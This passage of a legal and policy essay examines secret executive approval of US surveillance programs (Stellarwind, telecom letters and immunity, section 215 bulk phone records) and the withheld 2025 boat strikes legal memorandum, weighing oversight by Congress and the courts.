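The 15-day rule is the main difficulty. If a formal declaration of war gives a president 15 days without warrants, it would be strange for a resolution authorizing force to give him five years. Defenders can reply that the 15 days were meant to give Congress time to legislate, and that the resolution was the resulting legislation. But in October 2001 Congress also passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which enlarged the FISA court and made orders easier to get in some cases, while keeping the court's role. That is odd if members thought they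 had already removed that role for the enemy they were most worried about.

The White House, too, acted as if it was unsure of Congress's permission. In March 2004 Bush told Comey that he would end the program unless Congress changed FISA.

The surveillance of content therefore seems to belong in Jackson's weakest category, at least where one party was in the United States. Goldsmith's last argument was that the president could act even in that category, because FISA could not bind him here. That argument might succeed for messages between enemy commanders in Afghanistan, but it is less convincing for the calls of people in the United States, whose privacy Congress had passed FISA to protect.

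Even if the white paper was right about the law, the members of Congress who voted to authorize force had not chosen this program. They were in much the same position as the legislators in the tanker example.

### Who knew, and what the program achieved

Hayden first briefed the leaders of the two intelligence committees on October 25, 2001. By January 2007 the NSA had held 49 briefings for members of Congress and their staff, and Hayden said that nobody had suggested stopping the program. That count overstates how much Congress was told while the program was secret, because it includes more than a year of briefings after the *Times* story. Before the story, the few members who knew could not tell their colleagues, as with the atomic bomb, so their silence is poor evidence that Congress had acquiesced. Comey was troubled that the executive branch was ignoring an act of Congress without fully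 telling Congress that it was doing so.

The FISA court learned of the program almost by accident. James Baker, who ran the Justice Department office that brought applications to the court, noticed "strange, unattributed" language in an FBI application. After learning its source, he refused to handle any more applications containing information from the program unless the court knew about it. On January 31, 2002, the White House let officials tell the presiding judge, Royce Lamberth.

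Lamberth's successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, made the department remove information obtained through the program from its applications. She read a letter from Yoo about the president's authority during a visit to the White House, but was not allowed to keep it. Her requests that other judges be told about the program were not granted until January 2006. For more than two years, she was the only judge who knew that the president was bypassing the court Congress had created to approve surveillance, and her main task was to keep the program's results out of her colleagues' cases.

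Many intelligence officials thought the program filled a serious gap. Hayden told the Senate that it would almost certainly have found two of the September 11 hijackers if it had existed earlier. He also said it had helped show that the United States had fewer terrorist cells than people had feared.

In early 2006 the FBI studied a sample of the leads it had received from Stellarwind since 2001 and found that 1.2 percent were significant, meaning that they helped identify a terrorist, deport a suspect, or recruit an informant. A second study, of certain leads from August 2004 to January 2006, found none. Mueller said he would not judge a program by its percentage of hits, which is fair because one lead can matter a great deal. The CIA never systematically measured the program's value. The inspectors general concluded that the program had generally played a limited role in the FBI's work against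 terrorism.

Secrecy was part of the problem. FBI agents complained that the leads were too vague to act on, because headquarters could not say where they came from. At the CIA, too few of the analysts who might have used the information were cleared to see it.

### The six questions

Bush approved the program personally and repeatedly, so the record of presidential approval is much clearer than the one the Church Committee or the Iran-Contra investigators had. But a president's signature gives a program less legitimacy when he lacks the relevant facts. If Comey was right, Bush signed on March 11, 2004, without understanding why his own Justice Department would not. Secrecy kept critics away from the program, so their criticism did not reach the president.

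Through FISA, the public had already decided which surveillance secrets to allow. The law is a good example of second-order publicity, because Congress openly debated how the government could spy on people in the United States and let it hide the targets as long as a court approved. Stellarwind set those rules aside rather than filling a gap in them. Because the public still believed the rules applied, having a public law made citizens worse informed about what the government was doing.

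No statute clearly covered the program when it began, and FISA probably forbade the interception of content. The NSA could stop collecting and delete its files, so Stellarwind was far easier to reverse than the atomic bomb, but some effects were harder to undo. The Justice Department's inspector general recommended that the department consider whether it had to re-examine past terrorism prosecutions, because defendants might not have received evidence from the program they were legally entitled to see.

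After disclosure, the other branches took over in stages. The FISA court had begun supervising email metadata in July 2004, and it took on phone records in May 2006. In January 2007 a judge approved an unusual plan that let NSA officials, rather than the court, decide which foreign numbers to target. Another judge, Roger Vinson, refused to renew the order. He wrote that FISA reflected a balance Congress had struck between privacy and intelligence, and that he had to apply that balance until Congress changed it.

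That August, Congress passed the Protect America Act, which let the NSA intercept the communications of foreigners abroad from inside the United States without individual court orders. According to the inspectors general, the act gave the government broader powers than Bush had claimed in secret. This counts in Bush's favor, since it suggests that Congress accepted much of what he had wanted. It also weakens the excuse for not asking Congress in 2001, when a House committee had offered to help. As with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress approved the activity only from then on.

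## What secret approval gave the telephone companies

The NSA could not have run Stellarwind alone, because private companies owned the cables and switches that carried the calls. It got their help by telling them in letters that the president had approved the program. These companies are the closest real equivalent to the company with a presidential letter in its safe. The main difference is that they were helping with a government program rather than running their own.

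### What the letters contained

The fullest account of the letters is the *NSA IG Report*, a 2009 working draft by the agency's inspector general that leaked in 2013. It identifies the companies only as A to G. Companies A, B and C could give the NSA access to about 81 percent of international calls into and out of the United States. A and B had asked the agency "what can we do to help?" before President Bush signed the first authorization.

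In October 2001, NSA staff approached all three companies and told them that taking part was voluntary. All three agreed, and they began helping once they knew that formal letters were on the way. The NSA was receiving the content of calls more than a week before its director, Michael Hayden, sent the first letter on October 16.

In that letter, Hayden asked for international phone traffic, bulk call records, and data showing which computers were communicating. He wrote that the president had authorized the assistance under the Constitution, and that the attorney general agreed it was lawful. The NSA wrote again each time Bush renewed the program, and had sent 147 letters to five companies by December 2006. Nobody at Company D had the clearance to store its letters, so the NSA kept them.

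According to the *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program*, Alberto Gonzales told the inspectors general that the people cooperating at private companies needed to know the attorney general had approved the program. He apparently did not expect the president's approval to be enough for them.

### What the letters left out

The letters did not include the legal reasoning behind the program. The NSA lawyers who drafted them had not been allowed to read the Justice Department's original OLC opinion. The companies were therefore relying on the NSA, which was relying on the department's legal judgment.

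Officials also did not tell the companies about the doubts inside the government. In June 2003, Company C, worried about liability, asked for a written opinion from the attorney general and an order to comply. John Ashcroft wrote back on August 8 that the request was lawful and directed the company to comply. That same month, Patrick Philbin told Ashcroft that the reasoning behind the program was flawed, though its conclusions were probably right.

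The companies' only clue that the Justice Department had refused to certify the program came on March 12, 2004, when the NSA told them that the president's counsel, rather than the attorney general, had approved the latest authorization. An attentive company lawyer might have asked why, but could not have guessed that on the same day the FBI director was drafting a letter threatening to resign.

For the companies, the most dangerous omission from the early letters was a certification set out in federal wiretapping law. A company that helps with surveillance without a court order is protected from lawsuits if an authorized official certifies in writing that the law requires no warrant or court order, that the government has met all statutory requirements, and that it requires the company's help. According to the NSA Inspector General, the attorney general sent Companies A, B and C that certification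 on January 24, 2006, five weeks after the *New York Times* revealed the program. The earlier letters relied on the president's constitutional powers. Certifying that the government had met every statutory requirement would have been awkward, since John Yoo had conceded that the program was "in tension with FISA".

### Qwest and the others that declined

Qwest, a telephone company with 15 million customers, refused to give the government its call records. Officials had asked for them in the fall of 2001 without a warrant or the FISA court's approval, according to a lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive (Associated Press, 2006). The lawyer described "a disinclination on the part of the authorities to use any legal process", CBS News reported. Nacchio concluded that the requests violated the privacy requirements of the Telecommunications Act.

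According to anonymous sources in a *USA Today* article that Daily Kos reposted, Qwest's lawyers asked the NSA to take its proposal to the FISA court. One source recalled that the agency refused because the court "might not agree with them", and that it rejected a letter from the attorney general's office for similar reasons. Nacchio's successor ended the talks in late 2004, according to Talking Biz News' *Qwest misses opportunity for good biz press* (2006).

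ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* reports that Nacchio later alleged Qwest lost government contracts because he had turned down an NSA request on February 27, 2001. His claim calls for caution because he was appealing a conviction for insider trading, and the ABA Journal's *US Had Spy Program Before Sept. 11, Ex-CEO Says* reports that the lost contracts helped explain his optimistic forecasts for the company. A request made that February also could not have been part of Stellarwind, which Bush first authorized in October. But Qwest's legal objections do not depend on whether the government punished it.

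Companies could refuse to help, but they could not always get independent legal advice before deciding. The chief executives of Companies E and F agreed to help, but E's general counsel eventually decided against it, and F stayed out because of concerns about liability. When Company G's general counsel wanted advice from an outside lawyer, the NSA decided that telling more people was too risky and dropped its request for the company's help.

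### The lawsuits

After the program became public, customers sued the companies. By October 2007 there were more than forty lawsuits, seeking hundreds of billions of dollars in total, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2007* (2007). In the lead case, Tash Hepting and other customers accused AT&T of giving the government access to nearly all the communications passing through its domestic network.

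AT&T argued that a telephone company should be immune whenever officials assure it that surveillance is lawful, even if they are wrong. It cited *Smith v. Nixon* (1979), in which an appeals court rejected a claim against a company that had installed a wiretap after the "highest Executive officials" told it the wiretap was legal.

In *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* (2006), Judge Vaughn Walker of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the argument. He saw "a world of difference" between one wiretap and the mass interception that the customers alleged. He pointed out that Congress had specified the certification that would protect a company. Congress's requirements would be pointless if any official assurance were enough. AT&T's lawyer conceded that the company could have refused to help. According to EPIC, a privacy group, Walker also held that AT&T could not reasonably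 have believed the alleged surveillance was legal.

Even a company with the right certification had trouble using it in court, because the government claimed that whether any particular company had helped was a state secret. Walker was willing to let AT&T disclose whether it had a certification covering the content of calls. But the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found in 2007 that companies still could not use a certification as a defense, and that companies that had never helped could not prove it. A company with a secret presidential letter could face the same difficulty, since the government might forbid it to show the letter to a judge.

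### The immunity provision of 2008

A House bill would have let a court hear the secret evidence in the lawsuits against the telephone companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. Other proposals would have had the government cover the companies' costs. Congress instead chose to end the lawsuits through the FISA Amendments Act, which became law on July 10, 2008.

The Ninth Circuit's *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* (2011) sets out the provision, section 802. A court must dismiss a lawsuit against anyone for helping an intelligence agency if the attorney general certifies at least one of the following:

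- The FISA court ordered the help.
- The company had a written certification under the older surveillance laws.
- The government had issued a directive under FISA or the Protect America Act.
- The company helped with a presidential counterterrorism program after receiving a written assurance about it.
- The company did not provide the alleged help.

Congress wrote the ground about written assurances to cover Stellarwind. It applies only if the president authorized the activity between September 11, 2001 and January 17, 2007, and the activity was designed to detect or prevent a terrorist attack on the United States. The company must also have received a written request from the attorney general, or from the head or deputy head of an intelligence agency. The request must have indicated that the president had authorized the activity and that it had been "determined to be lawful".

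The activity did not have to be lawful. The provision also does not specify who must have determined that it was lawful, so the letter citing the president's counsel seems to qualify. In effect, Congress let the companies use a written assurance of presidential approval and legality as a defense in court, even if the assurance was wrong.

The judge must accept the attorney general's certification if "substantial evidence" supports it, which is a fairly lenient test. If the attorney general declares that disclosure would harm national security, the judge reads the certification in private and may not reveal which ground the certification relies on. The customers can submit evidence and legal arguments but cannot see classified material.

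Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed a public certification and a secret one. In the public version, he stated only that each company was protected on at least one ground, which could be that it had not helped at all. The customers could therefore lose without learning whether their telephone company had done what they accused it of.

Walker dismissed the cases in 2009, and the Ninth Circuit upheld section 802 on December 29, 2011. The customers had argued that the section let the attorney general cancel laws case by case, without any real standard, and made judicial review meaningless. The court answered that the attorney general was applying the law as Congress had written it, that the five grounds limited the attorney general's discretion, and that judges often defer to officials on questions of fact. It found the secrecy acceptable because the customers knew all five possible grounds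 and could contest each one.

The court also stressed that the customers could still sue the government, but doing so was difficult. Walker had dismissed one such suit, *Jewel v. National Security Agency*, in 2010 because the plaintiffs had not shown that the surveillance affected them personally. The Ninth Circuit revived it on the day it upheld the companies' immunity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency*. The immunity ruling did not address whether Stellarwind was legal.

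### Whether the companies deserved protection

Supporters of immunity judged the companies by what they could reasonably have known in October 2001, when many officials expected another attack and the Attorney General had vouched for the program. After reading the letters, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the companies had acted in good faith. It worried that having to fight these lawsuits would make companies hesitate over lawful requests in future, and that the country would lose intelligence. Senator Christopher Bond and three other Republicans added that the companies could not defend themselves while the government kept the evidence secret. That point is hard to answer, since the government had asked for the companies' help and prevented them from explaining it.

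The good-faith argument weakens with time, though. Suppose a police officer asks a locksmith to open a house where she says a gunman is hiding. If it turns out she had no right to enter, most people would not want the locksmith held liable. They might feel differently if she came back every six weeks for five years, and a public law had always specified which form she needed to bring.

The committee noted that telephone companies have an "unparalleled ability" to insist on the proper documents before they help. Qwest had asked the NSA to get a court's approval and withheld its records when the agency would not. By protecting companies that had asked for less, Congress gave the next company less reason to insist. The committee tried to prevent this by calling the immunity a "one-time response", but a company in the next emergency might reasonably expect Congress to forgive it too.

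Critics could also argue that if the secret letters had been enough, the companies would not have needed an act of Congress almost seven years later. One reply is that the state secrets privilege was the real obstacle, and that the companies might eventually have won. The privilege explains most of section 802, because even a company with a valid court order needed a way to use the order as a defense. But it does not explain why Congress added a separate ground for written assurances. If all the letters had met the older legal requirements, the ground for existing certifications would have covered them. The letters persuaded some companies to help, but they became a reliable defense only when Congress passed a public law making them one.

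### The six questions

The companies learned from the letters who had approved the program, but not who knew about it. Companies A, B and C were not officially aware of each other's participation. The public had accepted that companies would secretly help with surveillance under a law that specified the documents they needed, but the early letters did not meet that law's requirements. A company could stop helping at any time but could not take back the records it had already handed over.

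After the program was disclosed, the telephone companies were sued, and Congress then gave them immunity. The immunity has a fair claim to democratic legitimacy because Congress debated it openly, although the Senate committee first saw the presidential authorizations and legal opinions only nine days before it voted on the bill. The immunity does not make the program itself legitimate, because a legislature can excuse people for taking part in something without deciding that they were right to do it.

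The committee wrote that its immunity proposal "makes no assessment about the legality of the President's program". Its chairman, Senator Jay Rockefeller, supported immunity because he thought the administration, not the companies, should answer for the program. He also wrote that bypassing the FISA court and telling only a handful of members of Congress had "undermined the legitimacy and effectiveness of the program". Bond and his colleagues believed the program had been legal and necessary. Senators who disagreed about the program could therefore support the same immunity for the companies.

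## Bulk telephone records: approval inside all three branches

By early 2006, some telephone companies were getting nervous. They had been giving the NSA their customers' call records in bulk since 2001, as part of Stellarwind, with only letters to rely on. The *New York Times* had already revealed that the NSA was intercepting calls, and *USA Today* reporters were looking into the records. The government asked the FISA court for an order compelling the companies to help, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The board is a bipartisan watchdog within the executive branch.

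The court issued the order in May 2006. For the next seven years judges supervised the collection, officials briefed four committees of Congress about it, and Congress twice extended the law behind it. Most objections to secret approval concern a president acting alone, so this program is the hardest case for critics. If approval inside all three branches is enough for democratic legitimacy, the program had a good claim to it, even though hardly anyone outside the government knew it existed.

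### How "relevant" came to cover nearly every call

Under a 1998 law, the FBI could ask the FISA court for records from four kinds of business, such as car rental companies, if it had specific facts suggesting that the customer was a foreign agent. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 removed both limits. The FBI could now demand "any tangible things" from anyone for an authorized terrorism or intelligence investigation. Many people thought this went too far, and in March 2006, after a long public debate, Congress required the government to show reasonable grounds to believe that the things were "relevant to an authorized investigation".

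Meanwhile, executive branch lawyers were planning to use section 215 to obtain call records for the NSA. Nobody mentioned this plan in the public debate. In May they asked the court to order certain companies to hand over, every day, records of nearly all the calls they handled, including local ones. As before, the records would not include what anyone said.

The government admitted that most of the records would have nothing to do with terrorists. But it argued that all of them were relevant, because terrorists' calls were somewhere among the billions of others and the NSA could find those calls only by collecting everything and searching it later.

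Suppose a school lets its principal open any locker "relevant to" a theft. After a phone goes missing, she starts photographing the inside of every locker every day and keeping the pictures for five years. She explains that the phone must be in one of the lockers and that the pictures will help with future thefts too. Her reasoning isn't absurd, but it means "relevant" no longer limits what she can do.

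The government relied heavily on a 2004 decision in which Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly had let the NSA collect email metadata in bulk. Unlike the telephone program, that collection covered only channels relatively likely to carry terrorists' messages, a difference the government's memorandum did not discuss. The memorandum also did not address three legal problems. Section 215 gave records to the FBI, not the NSA. It did not clearly allow an order for records that did not exist yet. And another statute barred telephone companies from giving customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, which did not include a section 215 order. The government raised this last problem with the court only in late 2008.

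Judge Malcolm Howard signed the order on May 24, 2006, one day after the date on the government's memorandum. The ten-page order contained rules for using the records but no explanation of why the law allowed their collection. FISA court judges renewed it about every ninety days.

### From one number to 420,000

An analyst could search the records only by starting from a "seed", usually a telephone number. One of a small group of NSA officials first had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with a listed terrorist organization. The analyst could then use contact chaining, the tracing method used in Stellarwind, to go up to three steps, or "hops", from the seed.

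Suppose a suspect in Yemen phones a cousin in Ohio. The cousin is one hop from the suspect, the cousin's dentist is two hops away, and the dentist's other patients are three. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board calculated how quickly such a chain grows if every number has 75 contacts that have not already appeared:

- The first hop reaches 75 numbers.
- The second reaches 75 × 75, or 5,625.
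- The third reaches 5,625 × 75, or 421,875.

Real chains would be smaller, because people who call each other often have contacts in common. But the NSA used almost 300 seeds in 2012, and by the same arithmetic their chains would include more than 120 million numbers. That year the court also let the NSA keep the results of all these searches in a single store. Analysts could search it for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without needing to suspect that the number they entered was linked to terrorism.

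### What the judges had approved

The FISA court heard only from the government, so it depended on the government to describe the program accurately. In January 2009 it learned that the descriptions had been wrong from the beginning. The NSA automatically compared each day's new records with an "alert list" of nearly 18,000 numbers, but officials had found the required suspicion for fewer than 2,000 of them.

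The NSA said it had thought the court's rules applied only to data it had "archived". Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this explanation "strains credulity". The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told the court that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. Other violations emerged around the same time. In one five-day period, 31 analysts had searched the records without realizing it. The NSA had also put search results, including information about Americans, into a database that other agencies could open.

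Walton wrote that he no longer had confidence that the government was doing its utmost to comply. For six months he required the NSA to get the court's approval for each number it wanted to search. But he let the collection continue, because officials had repeatedly told the court that it was vital to national security.

Rachel Brand, one of two Oversight Board members who dissented from much of its report, saw this episode as evidence that oversight worked. The government had reported its own violations, and the court had supervised the repairs, years before the public knew anything. Her point is fair, and none of the earlier cases had a safeguard as strong as Walton's supervision. Still, for more than two years the judges had been approving a program that differed from the one the NSA was running, much as President Reagan had signed a finding without knowing about the Enterprise's profits.

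On August 29, 2013, after the program had become public, Judge Claire Eagan wrote the first FISA court opinion explaining why section 215 allowed it. Earlier judges may have had good reasons for approving the program, but writing them down might have exposed the gaps in the government's memorandum. Former judges of the court told the Board that they were comfortable hearing only the government's side on individual surveillance requests, but thought that hearing an opposing view would have greatly improved their decisions on new programs.

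### What Congress knew when it renewed the law

Section 215 was temporary, and Congress extended it for one year in February 2010 and for four more years in May 2011. Before those votes, the intelligence and judiciary committees of both chambers received the court's first order and the government's application. Committee rules kept other members from reading either document.

For those members, the executive branch wrote a five-page classified paper in 2009 and urged the intelligence committees to share it. Members could read it in a secure room for a limited time, but they could not photocopy it and had to leave their notes behind. Both committees offered it to all their colleagues before the 2010 vote. In 2011 the Senate committee offered an updated version to all senators, but the House committee did not offer it to other representatives. Representatives first elected in November 2010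 who did not sit on the committee therefore voted on section 215 without having been offered either paper.

The paper accurately reported the main fact, that the orders covered "substantially all" of the calls the companies handled, including calls within the United States. Its readers therefore learned more about the program than most legislators had learned about the atomic bomb. But the paper contained no legal reasoning and did not explain how many people's records a single search could reach. It mentioned compliance problems without indicating how serious Walton thought they were. Most members also had no aide with the clearance to help, and they could not ask an outside lawyer.

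During the Senate's 2011 debate on extending the Patriot Act, two Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, warned about how the government had secretly interpreted the law. Wyden said Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out, and Udall said they would be alarmed. Neither could reveal the interpretation. Their warnings made the secret shallower, since anyone listening now knew there was something to ask about, but a voter who asked could not get an answer. The Senate passed the extension by 72 to 23.

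At a public hearing on March 12, 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans". Clapper answered, "No, sir." When Wyden pressed him, he added, "Not wittingly." Wyden's office had sent him the question the day before. Clapper later apologized for a "clearly erroneous" answer and said he had been thinking of other kinds of surveillance.

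A truthful answer from Clapper would have disclosed a classified program, and even a refusal might have hinted at one. But he could have refused, and any such hint would have been accurate. Instead, his false answer gave people who had taken the senators' warnings seriously an official reason to stop worrying. Wyden knew the answer was false but could not tell the public why.

### The leak and the Oversight Board

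On June 5, 2013, *The Guardian* revealed the program, using documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The Oversight Board published its study in January 2014. Three of its five members concluded that section 215 did not authorize the program. They reasoned that the records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and that calling them all relevant left the word with no limit. The majority also relied on the points that the 2006 memorandum had not addressed.

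The Board examined twelve cases that intelligence agencies had described as successes for the program. It found no instance in which the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States or had directly helped to discover or stop an attack. The records mostly duplicated what the FBI had found by other means. After the police broke up a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, for example, the program supplied a telephone number for one of the plotters, but the FBI already knew who he was.

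The program had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect only once. The suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to al-Shabaab, a Somali terrorist group. The FBI had investigated him before, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him without the NSA.

Brand and the other dissenter, Elisebeth Collins Cook, objected to this way of measuring the program. Brand compared it to insurance, because the records might matter most in a future crisis, when analysts would need to trace a network quickly. Cook thought it was useful to rule people out and to know that a foreign plot had no American branch. These are real benefits, but they are hard to weigh because any program might prove useful in a crisis that has not happened yet.

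Both dissenters thought the government's reading of section 215 was reasonable. Cook noted that at least fifteen federal judges had accepted it, and she praised the government for bringing a controversial program before judges and legislators. Brand denied that a program or its legal basis "must necessarily be known to the public to be legitimate or lawful". Cook similarly argued that in a representative democracy, a use of a statute can be legitimate without public debate.

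Their argument has some merit. Voters elect representatives partly to handle matters they cannot follow themselves, and the intelligence committees exist to handle the secret ones. But a committee cannot pass a law, and the program's authority was supposed to come from a statute that the whole Congress had enacted. Many members who voted for the statute did not know how the government was interpreting it.

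The majority's recommendation was close to Thompson's second-order publicity. Officials could keep targets and operational details secret, but they should publish any statutory interpretation that an ongoing surveillance program affecting Americans depends on. Neither dissenter supported this recommendation.

### Whether Congress had ratified the program

Courts often presume that when Congress re-enacts a statute without changing it, Congress accepts the statute's settled interpretation. This is stronger than an argument from acquiescence, because Congress has at least voted on something. In October 2013 Judge Mary McLaughlin applied the presumption to section 215, in a memorandum included in a FISA court appendix (2018). She reasoned that before the 2011 vote many members of Congress knew about the program and the court's interpretation, and every member had the opportunity to learn about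 them.

A contract can bind people who never read it, but they can usually take it home and show it to a lawyer. The Board pointed out that in 2011 there was no court opinion for members of Congress to read, and that most of them were not allowed to see even the orders. Executive officials did hold briefings, which gives McLaughlin's claim some support, but members at those briefings would have heard only from people defending the program.

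The regular courts soon disagreed. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) could show standing to sue because one leaked document was an order to its telephone company. In December 2013 Judge William Pauley ruled in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* that the program was lawful and left Congress and the president to decide whether to continue it.

The Second Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that ruling on May 7, 2015, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, a case in which Wyden and Udall had filed a brief supporting the ACLU. The court held that section 215 did not authorize the program, so it did not need to decide whether the program was constitutional. It also rejected the ratification argument, reasoning that Congress could not have ratified a program that many of its members, and the entire public, did not know about.

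The decision left Congress free to approve the program. Judge Robert Sack noted in his concurrence in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Congress could in effect overrule the court by passing a new statute. Section 215 would expire in a few weeks, so the court did not order the collection to stop. The judges thought it "prudent to pause" for a debate in Congress, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. Clapper*.

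The Congressional Research Service's *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection* suggested that even renewing section 215 unchanged might now count as ratifying the program, because so much about it was public. Unlike in 2011, when Congress renewed the same text, members would have known what they were voting for.

### Moalin's appeal

Moalin and three other men appealed their convictions for sending al-Shabaab $10,900. After the leak, officials had used Moalin's case to defend the program. The FBI's deputy director, Sean Joyce, had told Congress that the bureau could not have reopened its investigation without the NSA's tip. The men argued that the wiretap evidence against them therefore came from an illegal search.

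The Ninth Circuit decided the appeal on September 2, 2020, more than fourteen years after the first court order. In *United States v. Moalin*, Berzon (2020) wrote for the court that the program had violated FISA. The government argued that Moalin's records, at least, had clearly been relevant. The judges answered that the law required the government to show relevance before collecting records, not after finding something useful in them. They thought the constitutional argument against the program had "considerable force" but did not rule on it.

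Moalin still lost. The judges read the classified file and concluded that the government had not needed his call records to justify the wiretap. They added that any public statements by officials suggesting otherwise were inconsistent with the file. So even after the program became public, officials apparently gave a misleading impression of its best-known success, and only people with access to the file could tell.

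### The USA FREEDOM Act and what became of it

On June 2, 2015, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection of telephone records starting in late November. Instead, the government could get a court order for the records connected to a particular number or other specific search term, and then for a second set of records based on the first. Telephone companies would keep the rest. Before voting, Congress heard from government officials and interest groups on both sides, according to a later study by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

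The act also gave the FISA court a panel of outside experts to call on when a case raises a new or significant legal question. The director of national intelligence must now review every decision containing a significant interpretation of the law and publish as much of it as practicable. If national security prevents publication, the director must at least release an unclassified summary of the interpretation. The executive branch still decides what to redact, but judges can no longer expect a major interpretation of surveillance law to stay secret indefinitely.

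The old program continued during a 180-day transition, and the ACLU asked the Second Circuit to stop it. The same judges had found bulk collection unlawful in May. In October, Lawfare (2015) reported that they had refused the ACLU's request because the new act authorized the collection until the transition ended. The NSA was still collecting the same kind of records, but Congress had now openly authorized it.

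The narrower replacement did not last long either. In 2018 the NSA began deleting the call records it had collected under the act, because technical errors had led it to receive some records it had no authority to receive. It stopped using the power in early 2019. Congress let section 215 expire in March 2020, but the publication rule had no expiry date. The expiry returned the law to its pre-2001 form, except for investigations already under way.

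### The six questions

Officials in two administrations sought the orders, at least fourteen FISA court judges and Pauley accepted the program as lawful, and Congress extended the statute twice. Only the covert action system comes close to this breadth of approval. The people who knew also included judges and members of the opposition party, the kind of variety that Pozen thinks makes a secret more democratic. But not all of them could act on what they knew. Walton did, while Wyden and Udall could vote against the law but could not publicly tell voters or most of their colleagues why.

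The public had accepted that the FISA court would keep surveillance targets secret, but not that it would keep its interpretation of the law secret. Nobody reading the word "relevant" in the statute could have guessed that the court took it to cover records of their routine calls. Both appeals courts that ruled on the question found that the statute did not cover the program, though the number of judges who disagreed shows that it was a closer question than Stellarwind's interception of calls.

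The program was easier to undo than most of the others. The NSA could stop collecting, and it had to delete most records within five years, although it could keep search results for longer. That gave the 2013 disclosure a practical effect that the Hiroshima announcement could not have had. Congress learned what the government had been doing under its law, argued about it for two years, and ended the program.

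## The boat strikes memorandum of 2025

In September 2025 the Trump administration began a military campaign against small boats that it accuses of carrying drugs. American forces blow up the boats, and officials announce the strikes on social media with short videos. When asked why the strikes are legal, officials refer to an OLC memorandum that they refuse to publish. The government is therefore hiding only its legal reasoning, whereas with the telephone records it hid the program as well. By the end of September 2026 the strikes had killed 234 people, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026).

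### From the directive to the memorandum

The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights, another legal advocacy group, sued to obtain the memo. The judge in their case, Engelmayer (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, gives this sequence:

- **July 25, 2025:** President Trump issued a directive authorizing the Defense Department to use military force against "foreign criminal groups" that the government had designated as terrorist organizations.
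- **August 5:** Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued an "execute order" for lethal strikes on suspected drug boats.
- **September 2:** The military carried out the first strikes, in the Caribbean. It later expanded the campaign to the eastern Pacific.
- **September 5:** OLC issued its memorandum.

Trump announced a strike on September 2 and described the targets as "positively identified" members of a Venezuelan gang, according to ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026). Hegseth's order reportedly did not require the military to positively identify any individual before an attack.

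OLC finished the memo three days after the first strikes, but the government maintains that its lawyers had given the advice earlier. *Declaration of Ryan Watzel* (Watzel, 2026), a sworn statement by an OLC official, describes a meeting several weeks before September 5 with lawyers from the White House, the National Security Council and three other agencies. According to the declaration, OLC advised them before Trump decided to use force, and the memo recorded that advice and explained it in more detail. White House lawyers requested the memo, and a deputy assistant attorney general signed it.

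Some press reports give an earlier date, including one from Common Dreams that dates the opinion to July 2025. Reporters may have been dating the advice rather than the document. The difference matters because lawyers who write an opinion after the killing has started are under pressure to call it lawful, since changing their minds would mean accusing their colleagues of a crime.

### What people outside the executive branch know of the reasoning

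Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, described the memo publicly after officials showed it to him in November 2025. His remarks appear in the plaintiffs' brief, *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (Stein, Kaufman and colleagues, 2026). Himes said the memo was 48 or 49 pages long and treated the campaign as a "non-international armed conflict", meaning a war between a state and an organized armed group. He said such a conflict requires violence too severe for the police to handle and a group with a hierarchy, plans and objectives like those of an army.

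The legality of the strikes depends largely on whether such a war exists. In a war, soldiers may kill enemy fighters without trying to arrest them. If there is no war, the people on the boats are criminal suspects, and the ACLU argues that the government may kill them only as a last resort against an imminent threat. It also argues that drug trafficking is a crime rather than the "protracted armed violence" that the law of war requires.

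Other details come from unnamed sources. Trump has said that the drugs on each destroyed boat would have killed 25,000 Americans, but current and former officials told The Intercept (2025) that OLC relied on a different argument, the "revenue generating target theory", under which the drugs are a military target because selling them raises money. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the memo also refers to an argument that cocaine and fentanyl could count as chemical weapons. CNN's sources described a secret list of cartels that the military could attack.

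If The Intercept's sources are right, the government's legal case for the strikes depends on money, while the public has been arguing about overdoses. Someone could therefore refute everything the president has said about the strikes without addressing OLC's argument.

### What Congress could read

On October 7, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi refused to tell a Senate committee whether the memo existed. At another Senate hearing that day, Charles Young, a former Defense Department lawyer, said he had seen it. He said lawyers from the CIA, the State Department, the White House, the Justice Department and the military had worked on the question together. When Senator Jeanne Shaheen suggested sharing the memo with Congress, Young answered that the decision wasn't his and that the Obama administration had long withheld its legal basis for other strikes.

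The administration showed the memo to a group of senators on October 29 and held more briefings over the following days. Hegseth, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and an OLC official briefed twelve members of Congress from both parties on November 5. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said officials at that briefing cited the memo to argue that they did not need Congress's approval. By mid-November, members and their staffs could read the memo, according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*.

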